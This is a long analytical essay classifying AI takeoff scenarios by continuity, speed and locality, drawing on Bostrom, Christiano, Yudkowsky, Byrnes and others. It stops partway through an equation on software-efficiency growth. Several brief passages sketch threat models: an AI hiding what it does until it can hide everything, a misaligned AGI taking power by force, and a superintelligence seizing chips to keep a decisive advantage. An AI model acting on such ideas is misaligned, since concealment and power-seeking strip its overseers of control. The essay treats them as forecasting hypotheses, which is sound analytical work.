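# Combining the continuity, speed and locality of AI takeoff into scenarios

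## Three dimensions of AI takeoff and their eight combinations

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one again, and Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes weak versions of this loop that already exist, in which AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

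Takeoff is separate from timelines, the term for how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. Two people can both expect human-level AI in 2028 and still disagree about whether the stage after it will take a week or forty years. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that disagreement about the length of takeoff now explains most of the dispute over how dangerous AI is. She thinks many people who aren't worried expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a person can) quite soon, but expect it to change the physical world very slowly.

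The debate has often run several questions together. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, opens by asking whether AGI will look like a breakthrough within a small group, glossed as "fast takeoff", or like a continuous acceleration spread more widely. That one contrast covers whether progress breaks from its trend, how long it takes, and how many groups take part. An AI safety textbook, CeSIA's *Takeoff*, pulls the three apart and points out that a fast takeoff can be continuous and a slow one discontinuous. (The textbook adds a fourth factor, how similar the AI systems of the period are to one another, which plays no part in the combinations below.)

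Writers also define the start and end of a takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to "strong superintelligence". Bostrom's "crossover", the point where the AI's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, falls between the two, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* explains. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has milestones running from the full automation of coding to AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly starts the clock when AI could easily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI could take over every one, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020.

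From here on, "takeoff" means the period from when AI can do nearly all AI research to when it is far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive work. The period starts there because that is roughly when AI can keep improving AI without people. A great deal of upheaval may come earlier, but it doesn't count towards the takeoff's length.

### Speed

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, which leaves those lasting weeks unclassified. Other writers divide the range differently. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) calls a transition of many months or years "soft". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses "fast" for anything from minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow"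 for months to years. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom, soft for Sarma and slow in the 2026 paper.

By Christiano's measure, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. The measure doesn't depend on how long the takeoff itself lasts. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% recently. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore includes several years of extraordinary growth before output first doubles in a single year. A takeoff that failed the test would be historically rare. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, looked for past periods in which the world economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found only two candidates, both before 3,000 BC, and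 one coincides with the beginning of agriculture.

A numerical example shows how much the two measures can differ. Its main assumption, taken from the discussion under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, is that AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. World output is therefore the sum of human and AI output. The example also assumes that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, and that AI output starts at 1.4.

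| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 4.2 | 107.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.6 | 118.7 | 11% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.8 | 147.1 | 24% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 113.4 | 226.0 | 54% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 340.2 | 456.1 | 102% |

Suppose world output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, and the first year in which it doubles begins at about year 4. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is slow. If AI reaches human level at year 3 and is far beyond it by year 5, the same takeoff lasts two years by Bostrom's measure, which makes it moderate. The two classifications are compatible because Christiano's four-year interval begins three years before the period Bostrom measures.

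The verdict also depends on how fast AI output grows. If it grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI output was only 12% of human output, and the world economy would have grown by just 26% over the previous four years. That takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output grows exponentially at a constant rate. The original post, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, makes the general point that AI can advance gradually and barely affect world output until it is close to transformative. Even the tripling curve fails an additional condition of Christiano's test, which is that an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. On that curve, the first two-year doubling begins shortly after year 2, when world output has grown by only about 44% in eight years (if the economy had been growing at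 3% a year before that).

Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If the economy doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and a ratio of 2 or less as slow. For comparison, each of the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 came two to three times as quickly as the one before.

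These economic measures track how abruptly growth picks up but reveal little about how long the takeoff lasts. The word "slow" hides the difference, as Raemon complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. When progress is smooth, early AI systems help build later ones, so a smooth path may well reach the end sooner in calendar time than a path on which nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until late. Davidson similarly notes that if the resources needed to train AGI stay the same, a faster takeoff implies a longer wait for AGI, because weaker systems did less to speed up its development. It is clearer to use "speed" only for calendar duration and to treat abruptness separately.

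### Continuity

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the most usable measure of abruptness, which expresses a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units when last measured, five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years as substantial and one of a hundred years as large.

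Years are a good unit partly because AI ability has no natural scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Counting in years avoids this problem, provided the forecaster extends a straight line for Elo and an exponential for the odds. A program that arrives ten years early in Elo then also arrives ten years early in odds.

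The yardstick doesn't determine which trend to extend. Suppose effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, then four, eight and sixteen times in the next three. A forecaster who extends the first year's exponential finds sixteen years of progress in year five, a jump of fifteen years. Another forecaster looking at the same data, who noticed that the yearly number of doublings itself keeps doubling, finds no jump.

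Such curves don't need anything strange to happen partway. In the simplest growth model that Ord discusses, an AI's capability $A$ improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

where $k$ is a constant. If $p$ equals 1, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If $p$ is above 1, the growth rate climbs for as long as the model holds, and no part of the equation ever changes. The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares progress of this kind to the side of Mount Everest, which rises continuously from one millimetre to the next and is still no place to ski. The same post reports Davidson's forecast of about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, describe a steeper case. A lab that can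 replace its staff with AI multiplies its workforce 100,000 times over, and could have vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

AI Impacts' procedure would probably classify the early part of such a takeoff as a jump, because its researchers mostly fit straight lines and exponentials, and usually accept that a faster growth mode has begun only after two surprises in a row. This approach is sensible for ship sizes over a century but awkward for a takeoff that may be over in two years, because there may be little left to forecast by the time the data justify a new trend.

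Steps alone don't make progress jumpy, either. AI developers release models one at a time, and Ord stresses that each turn of the feedback loop takes a while to complete, so capability rises in steps. If each step lands on the existing trend, progress is smooth in the sense that matters here. A sudden change in capability's growth rate, without a step in capability itself, is a harder case. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts both kinds of change as discontinuous. The narrower definition below leaves out changes in growth rate, because otherwise the speedup when a lab automated its research would make almost any explosion jumpy by definition.

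A takeoff is smooth if progress follows its earlier trend, including any acceleration already visible in the data. It is jumpy if a single step, such as one discovery or one trained model, delivers as much progress as many years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' figure of ten years is a reasonable rough minimum for "many".

### Locality

A central issue in the Foom debate, a long argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, was whether one project could pull away from everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could outgrow the world's ability to control it. Hanson doubted that one project would quickly match the capacity of the whole world, a criticism he repeated when reviewing Bostrom's book, according to *Superintelligence 6*. But he also thought AI could have the world economy doubling within months, so he treated the speed of takeoff as separate from its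 locality.

A takeoff is local if one project outstrips everyone else combined, and global if many projects and countries advance together. A project is a company, state programme or other group that develops frontier AI under single control. The project with the best model may not outstrip everyone else combined, because if it owns few chips to run the model on, its AI systems do less cognitive work in total than everyone else's.

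People describe a lead in two ways that are easy to confuse. Lead time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current ability, and the capability ratio is how many times as capable the leader is at a given moment. The same six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Ord warns for this reason that AI that improves AI widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and makes a winner-take-all contest more likely. Planned Obsolescence extends this argument to physical technology, where a six-month lead in AI might become a lead of centuries in weapons.

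Cotra's weapons example is about a country, but whether a takeoff counts as local can depend on whether we compare countries or projects. If three American companies were equally advanced and nobody abroad were within two years of them, no project would have outstripped the others, so the takeoff wouldn't be local in the sense used here. Yet a government in Beijing or Brussels would be unlikely to call it global. If Washington then merged the three companies, the takeoff might immediately become local without any technical progress. The labels below refer to projects, and leads that belong to countries are identified as such.

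A local takeoff makes it more likely that the leader will gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. But the leader could be far ahead and still lack this advantage, since rivals might hold nuclear weapons or control the factories that make the leader's chips.

### Capability and impact

Everything so far could describe either what AI systems are able to do or how they have affected the world. Davidson calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and shows that either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, so that a fast capabilities takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff. Impact takeoff could instead be the faster of the two if delays to adoption shrink as AI improves. In Davidson's extreme example of this, regulators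 block nearly all economic use until a misaligned AGI (one whose goals conflict with those of people) suddenly takes power by force. RAND's 2026 review of forecasting, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, also distinguishes capability gains from their spread through the economy.

Measures based on world output track AI's impact, and they fail to capture one of the main positions in the debate. Yudkowsky, replying to Christiano's test, expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds and machines take the planet apart, so economic statistics would show nothing unusual up to the last day. Cotra's picture of a fast takeoff on Planned Obsolescence has a milder version of the same problem. AI improves smoothly to far beyond human level inside a company within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less.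 Progress that looked continuous to the AI researchers would look like a sudden jump to the public.

Capabilities can also be local while their benefits are widely shared, for example if a single lab held all the leading systems and rented them out everywhere. To avoid ambiguity, the three labels describe capabilities unless the text says otherwise.

### Cut-offs and borderline cases

From here on, a fast takeoff lasts less than about three years, and a slow one lasts more than about ten. These cut-offs are a convention. This definition of "fast" is much looser than Bostrom's, since it includes all of his fast takeoffs and the shorter of his moderate ones. The two-year takeoff in the worked curve is fast here, although it is moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Three years is short compared with the time governments usually need to pass a law and build an agency to enforce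 it, while ten years is enough time to do both and to build new chip factories.

Takeoffs of between three and ten years are neither fast nor slow. Anyone arguing about such a case has to make an argument that holds under both labels or state which label it relies on. If two projects are level with each other and far ahead of the rest, the takeoff is neither local nor global and should be described without either label. A takeoff that includes a step worth two or three years of progress is still smooth apart from that step. A takeoff that changes type partway, for instance from local to global when a thief copies the leading model, gets one label for each stage.

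Each combination takes its name from continuity, speed and locality, in that order.

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Jumpy-fast-local | One lab finds a missing insight, and within days its AI outstrips the rest of the world while the economy still looks ordinary. |
| Smooth-slow-global | AI improves along its old trend for twenty years, and companies in many countries sell systems of similar ability throughout. |
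| Smooth-fast-local | A lab replaces its researchers with copies of its AI, and progress accelerates steadily to far beyond human level within a year, out of rivals' reach. |
| Smooth-fast-global | Dozens of projects automate their research at about the same time, copy one another's methods, and pass far beyond human level together within two years. |
| Smooth-slow-local | A state programme that controls most of the world's advanced chips draws steadily away from everyone else over fifteen years. |
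| Jumpy-fast-global | A published algorithm is worth twenty years of progress, and labs everywhere have it running on their existing chips within weeks. |
| Jumpy-slow-local | A secret breakthrough puts one project decades ahead, but it then needs twelve years of building chips and factories to get far beyond human level. |
| Jumpy-slow-global | Several large breakthroughs arrive years apart, and each spreads around the world before the next one comes. |

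## How far the three dimensions constrain one another

Public debate about takeoff has mostly used two of the eight combinations. In jumpy-fast-local, a breakthrough gives one group an overwhelmingly capable AI almost overnight. In smooth-slow-global, AI improves gradually for decades while many companies and countries adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* associates slow takeoff with time to prepare and competition between many groups, and fast takeoff with very little warning. According to Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the journalist Ezra Klein used the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* to represent "two different visions" of the next few years. Writers who ask about each dimension separately may still combine their answers in a familiar way. In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*,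 Baumann (2017) asks separately how long takeoff will last and whether advanced AI will be a single agent or a distributed system like the economy, then leans towards a soft takeoff, long timelines and distributed AI.

If the dimensions really did move together, the other six combinations would be empty and nobody would need to plan for them.

### Jumpy-fast-local

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes the classic version of this scenario, which Yudkowsky did most to popularise. A small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs very little computing power, and the world is still much like today's.

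In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano's main objection is that an incredibly intelligent AI will have a slightly worse predecessor, which would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be predecessors but doubts that they will be nearly as useful. He argues that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed only an hour before the first critical one, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. He also argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of their impact on the world.

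Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, and that the qualities engineers try to improve usually improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain still opened up a huge range of new abilities, so designs with that property exist and developers may come across one. The chimpanzee example is good evidence that a jump is possible, but much weaker evidence that developers will make the jump before less general methods have become very powerful.

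Some of Yudkowsky's other examples concern impact. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does will wait to act until it can hide everything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes up most of the time. In both cases a small, smooth improvement in ability could have a sudden effect on the world, so neither example is a reason to expect capabilities to jump.

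Byrnes reaches a similar scenario without relying on AI to improve itself. Byrnes thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, and that a different learning algorithm will. Byrnes's evidence is the human brain, whose design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet that one design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the brain's learning algorithm works, so there is at least one very powerful algorithm still to find.

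Byrnes puts numbers on what follows:

- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* has millions of person-years for the same gap.
- In calendar time this stage would last two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it. (Fifteen people would do 30 person-years of work in two years.)
- Training would need about 1,000 times less computing power than developers were using for language models in 2022. One gaming graphics card might be enough.

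The research estimate is so low because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful early and then struggle to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Little research would therefore remain by the time the system could do anything that language models can't.

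One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that a proof can be elegant and still very hard to find.

A commenter on Byrnes's post applies Christiano's argument to the new algorithm. Someone will have a worse version before anyone has the full one. Developers could run it on an enormous cluster of chips to make up for its inefficiency, or combine it with language models. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Simple ideas can also take a long time to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but they took many years to reach their present level.

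Byrnes had anticipated this argument. Gradual progress would require something to slow it between the first impressive results and superintelligence, and Byrnes can't see what that would be. The commenter suggests that inefficiency could, because early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while.

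Much depends on whether an incomplete version of the algorithm works at all. niplav (2024) points out in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* that a conventional algorithm that is 99% finished usually gives none of the benefit, although people who work with neural networks expect continuous improvement. The commenter's picture seems more natural for a learning system that developers can run on more chips and train for longer. But it assumes that someone will run an obscure, half-working method on a huge cluster, and Byrnes expects the method to look unimpressive until very late.

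### Smooth-slow-global

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this combination in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the process they have in mind. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Each step depends on the previous ones, and the process takes decades.

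In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Institutions can be slow to modernise. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mainly a claim about impact. They say that change will be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their position on capabilities also counts as smooth and slow, because they reject fast takeoffs and expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, so they might not accept that there is anything to take off to. Their scenario is global because they think AI improves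 through use across many industries, and if so, a lab working in isolation can't get far ahead.

The main objection is that AI companies can skip most of this process. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from the most cautious ones. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI labs are the boldest users, because they face little regulation, are very good at using AI and have strong reasons to use it on their own research. If that research produces superintelligence, the labs can then use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing the officials who write the rules.

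Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because building powerful AI also runs into external bottlenecks. Their earlier example was self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed driving on real roads, where mistakes can do serious harm. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the long delay may only show how much data the AI of that period needed. This objection is strong against the claim that capabilities will progress slowly, since a lab can do most AI research on its own computers. It is weaker against the claim that AI's impact will be slow, because a lab with a highly capable model still has to deal with hospitals and factories, at least at first.

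Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that anyone who mixes the two worldviews may end up with an inconsistent one. The warning is fair for theories of how technology changes society, but it doesn't show that continuity, speed and locality are inseparable. The two camps agree about continuity. AI Futures Project accepts that self-improvement won't arrive at a single moment, and says its own model contains no discontinuities.

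### Continuity and speed

Two labels contradict each other if their definitions can't both be true of the same takeoff. More often the definitions are compatible, but whatever causes one makes the other less likely. Some other pairs are improbable only because they require an unusual event.

Continuity and speed don't contradict each other. Suppose that getting from AI that can do nearly all AI research to AI far beyond humans takes 16 doublings of effective compute. The number is invented, but it is the same for each of these paths:

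| Path | Doubling time | Largest single step | Length of takeoff | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 year | None | 16 years | Smooth-slow |
| Accelerating growth | 6 months at first, then 20% shorter each time | None | 2.4 years | Smooth-fast |
| Medium jump, then steady growth | 2 years | 8 doublings, worth 16 years | 16 years | Jumpy-slow |
| Large jump, then steady growth | 2 years | 15 doublings, worth 30 years | 2 years | Jumpy-fast |

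The only strict limit is that a jump can't cover the whole distance if the takeoff is to be slow.

Even a single smooth model can give very different takeoff lengths. Davidson's median forecast is about three years from 20% automation to full automation, but niplav gives the 10th percentile as 0.8 years and the 90th as 12.5 years.

A jump makes a fast takeoff more likely, mainly because of spare hardware. In a "hardware overhang", the world already has enough chips to run a great deal of powerful AI but lacks the software. Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, point out that an overhang doesn't cause a jump by itself, because gradually improving AI would use up the spare chips little by little. But if a jump happens for some other reason, the new system can use all of them at once, which makes the jump much bigger. A jump can therefore be followed by slow growth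 only if the existing chips don't help much, for example because the new method runs only on hardware nobody has built yet.

A single takeoff can also include both gradual and explosive progress. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes AI that improves gradually until it is a little below human level in general intelligence, then crosses a threshold and improves explosively. The page quotes Eric Drexler, a researcher known for work on nanotechnology and AI, who thinks that any fast takeoff is likely to begin in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". He finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI will arrive before weaker systems that a clever and well-funded group could use to decisive effect.

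By the definitions used here, the explosion in a soft-hard case is a fast takeoff, and most of the gradual part comes before takeoff begins. The explosion is smooth if only the growth rate changes at the threshold, and jumpy if capability suddenly increases by many years' worth of progress.

The soft-hard case is reassuring in only some of the ways that Christiano's picture is. People would see well in advance that AI was going to transform the world, and policymakers would have time to respond. But Issawiki notes that safety methods developed on the earlier systems might not work on very different later ones. The first project past the threshold might also have a huge advantage, even over rivals with good AI of the older kind.

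Yudkowsky rejects Christiano's account of the period before takeoff, since he explicitly denies that the world economy will double over four years before the end comes. The page is therefore wrong to also suggest that the two may not disagree because Christiano is describing that period and Yudkowsky the takeoff itself.

The word "slow" has made such disputes harder to follow. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect slow takeoffs usually expect the big impacts to come later. Both descriptions can be right, because "sooner" is relative to the arrival of superintelligence and "later" is relative to the present. Suppose one forecaster expects superintelligence in 2030 with almost no effects beforehand, and another expects it in 2040, with AI transforming the economy from 2033. The second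 forecaster expects big impacts seven years before superintelligence, but three years later than the first forecaster does.

Cotra uses "slow" in another sense in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On this "slow" view, AI has to automate the physical side of AI production before the feedback loop starts, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years. Cotra contrasts this view with that of sceptics who expect no takeoff at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor are much closer to those sceptics. People arguing over whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow" may therefore all expect upheaval within years.

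### Speed and locality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the leading project's head start. Suppose the nearest follower is three months behind. If takeoff lasts one week, the leader finishes about twelve weeks before the follower starts. If it lasts three years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for two years and nine months.

A very fast takeoff is usually local because a one-week takeoff could be global only if many projects started within days of one another. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence without a common cause.

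An overlap doesn't guarantee that the projects stay level. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader on the accelerating path in the table, which lasts 2.4 years. When the leader starts, three months is half a doubling, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. By the time the leader finishes, doublings take less than a week and three months is nearly seven doublings, so the leader is about 110 times as capable. Twenty such followers, each with as many chips as the leader, would together have about 14 times the leader's effective compute at the start but less than a fifth of it at the end. Takeoff would change from global to local even though the lead stayed at three months.

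If takeoff is shorter than the gap between the leader and the follower, the leader will therefore outstrip everyone for a while. A longer takeoff can also be local, depending on how sharply progress accelerates and whether the follower stays three months behind. Followers may close the gap by copying, or the leader may widen it by buying more chips.

Finishing first may also give only a temporary lead. In the one-week case, the follower starts its own takeoff twelve weeks after the leader finishes. If AI runs into a natural limit, the follower will reach that limit too, unless the leader stops it. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use the term "AI enforcement" for an AI preventing others from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and note that the first AI to gain one might be able to keep it. A short takeoff therefore gives the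 leader a chance to make its position permanent, but the leader must be willing and able to take it.

With a slow takeoff, the same comparison favours a global outcome. A project would need a lead of more than ten years to finish before its rivals started. Otherwise it would have to stay ahead for a decade or more while rivals were also taking off and had plenty of time to copy its methods, hire its staff or steal its models. A lead in ideas alone is unlikely to last that long. CeSIA notes in its textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, that a lead in chips might, because an organisation with far more computing power could use its better AI to attract investment and design better hardware, extending its lead. A slow takeoff can therefore be local, but only if something stops rivals from getting what they need to catch up.

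### Continuity and locality

Jumps favour a single project because one project usually makes the jump first. That project then has a lead worth many years of ordinary progress, whereas under smooth progress the leader is typically only one or two models ahead. Martin and Eth therefore think it highly likely that a jump will leave one project in front, at least initially.

But the group that discovers a jump may not be able to keep it to itself. In Byrnes's scenario, superintelligence requires so little computing power that a small group could reach it, but tens of thousands of groups around the world could also train a superintelligence once the method was known. Byrnes also thinks the path there runs through researchers who openly publish their work on toy models. If the decisive idea came out in a paper, many groups might start using it within days of one another. Theft could also spread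 a jump, and a shared cause, such as a new chip that went on sale to every lab at once, could give many labs the same jump together.

Byrnes nevertheless expects a local result, because the first superintelligence could seize more chips and use the extra ability to seize still more. This works only if the leader gets that far before anyone else has put the idea into practice. Bostrom's comparison applies again, but the gap is now the time others need to learn of the idea and use it. That might be years if the idea is kept secret, or a few weeks once it is published, which is about as long as Byrnes thinks a full training run would take.

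Smooth progress doesn't guarantee many competitors. Martin and Eth suggest that advanced AI may have such high fixed costs that most groups can't afford to compete, and that leaders may be able to extend their leads by spending their profits on more hardware. According to Issawiki's reconstruction, Christiano expects a more even contest because the runners-up will have AI almost as good as the leader's and can use it to defend themselves. This argument is persuasive when a lead of a few months means a small difference in ability, but much less so when it means a hundredfold difference.

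### Martin and Eth's model

Martin and Eth's post describes part of a larger project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk, which maps disagreements about AI as boxes joined by arrows. Each box is a disputed hypothesis, and each arrow shows that a belief about one should affect belief in another. Their starting point is AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. This part of the model has four outputs:

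- whether there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that capabilities grow roughly hyperbolically over a wide range;
- whether capabilities jump around human level for reasons other than self-improvement;
- how fast the economy grows once the technology has matured;
- whether capabilities end up spread across many comparable systems or concentrated in one or a few.

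Software can cause an intelligence explosion if three conditions hold. Improvements must not become steeply harder to find, there must be no ceiling just above human level, and progress must depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. Hardware can also cause one if AI researchers design better hardware that then runs more AI researchers. Martin and Eth admit they left out a third possibility, in which neither software nor hardware could cause an explosion alone but the two together could.

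Whether AI jumps to human level depends on what is still missing. If it is hardware, a jump happens only if AI with slightly less computing power is much less capable. If it is software, the last idea might deliver a large share of the total progress, which is more likely when few ideas remain (at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs). Martin and Eth assume for simplicity that breakthroughs are all about the same size. The last idea might also be one that everything else needs in order to work. Martin and Eth give the example of brain emulation, where doing 99% of the work towards a software copy of a brain presumably doesn't give you 99% of the brain's abilities.

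The outputs influence one another unevenly. Martin and Eth assume that an intelligence explosion would directly affect economic growth, making it hyperbolic too. Without one, they expect growth to be exponential but faster than today. Judging by the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the economy might then double every few days or weeks. They don't list jumps as a factor in economic growth, but they do treat them as a strong influence on concentration.

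Economic speed affects concentration only indirectly. In a fast-growing economy, leaders can pull ahead more easily than laggards can imitate them, and they gain more from keeping innovations secret. Concentration also becomes more likely if leaders absorb or eliminate their competitors. But Martin and Eth note that even in an explosion, progress could accelerate uniformly, giving nobody a chance to pull ahead.

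They then summarise their understanding of four well-known positions:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human level | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Hyperbolic, with no significant doublings along the way | Hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year along the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles in years or longer |
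| Spread across many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the four profiles in the table, the one with a jump has concentrated AI, and the three without a jump have widely spread AI. In the model itself, high fixed costs or reinvested profits could produce concentrated AI without a jump, so continuity doesn't determine locality. The table lacks a profile that is both smooth and local because of whose views Martin and Eth chose to summarise.

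Their question about concentration also covers only what happens by default, and excludes a Manhattan Project-style effort that gathers most of the world's research in one place. They handle that possibility in another part of the model, so a smooth takeoff led by a state programme wouldn't show up in this output.

Martin and Eth also simplify their account of continuity by treating intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly the same thing. They give an example of how this could mislead. Suppose ten times as much computing power raises a language model's accuracy on a test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend. If the larger model can plan over a year and the smaller one only over a day, the larger one might be able to run a company while the smaller one can do little more than write news articles. Usefulness would then have jumped even though accuracy improved smoothly. They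 would prefer to measure usefulness, but acknowledge that most of the available evidence concerns test scores.

In the AI Safety Atlas, CeSIA offers a simpler typology of four curves, one for each combination of slow or fast and continuous or discontinuous takeoff. It treats concentration separately, and says that fast takeoffs tend towards a single leader and slow ones towards many. But CeSIA defines speed partly by duration and partly by the shape of the curve. Slow takeoffs typically follow a straight line or an exponential, while in fast ones the growth rate rises.

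A takeoff can be slow by the shape of its capability curve but fast by elapsed time, or the reverse. If AI doubled in capability every day, its growth would be exponential, which counts as slow by shape, although 16 doublings would take just over two weeks. If the first doubling took ten years and each one after it took 20% less time than the last, the takeoff would count as fast by shape, although 16 doublings would take 49 years.

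The confusion probably comes from a change of labels. CeSIA credits its drawings to Martin and Eth, whose own four graphs show progress with and without an intelligence explosion, and with and without a jump. They treat speed as a separate output. This matters for classifying Hanson, who expects no intelligence explosion but thinks the economy could double every month. A typology based on the shape of the curve would put him with the sceptics.

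## A smooth, fast explosion inside one lab

None of the four positions that Martin and Eth summarised combines smooth progress with a single leader. Recent growth models show how AI could progress smoothly and still far surpass human level within three years. Most of these models describe a single lab or the field as a whole and leave out rivals, so a separate argument is needed to show that the growth would stay within one lab.

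### The software loop

Suppose a lab has a fixed stock of chips and an AI that can do its researchers' work. The lab runs as many copies as the chips allow, and the copies look for ways to run the AI with less compute. When they halve the compute each copy needs, the lab can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement. If progress keeps accelerating, the result is a software explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* compares this loop with longer ones that run through chip design and chip factories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI already speeds up the company's research, although it can't yet design its own successor without people.

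The usual equation for this loop adapts a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. As Ord explains, software efficiency $A$ improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

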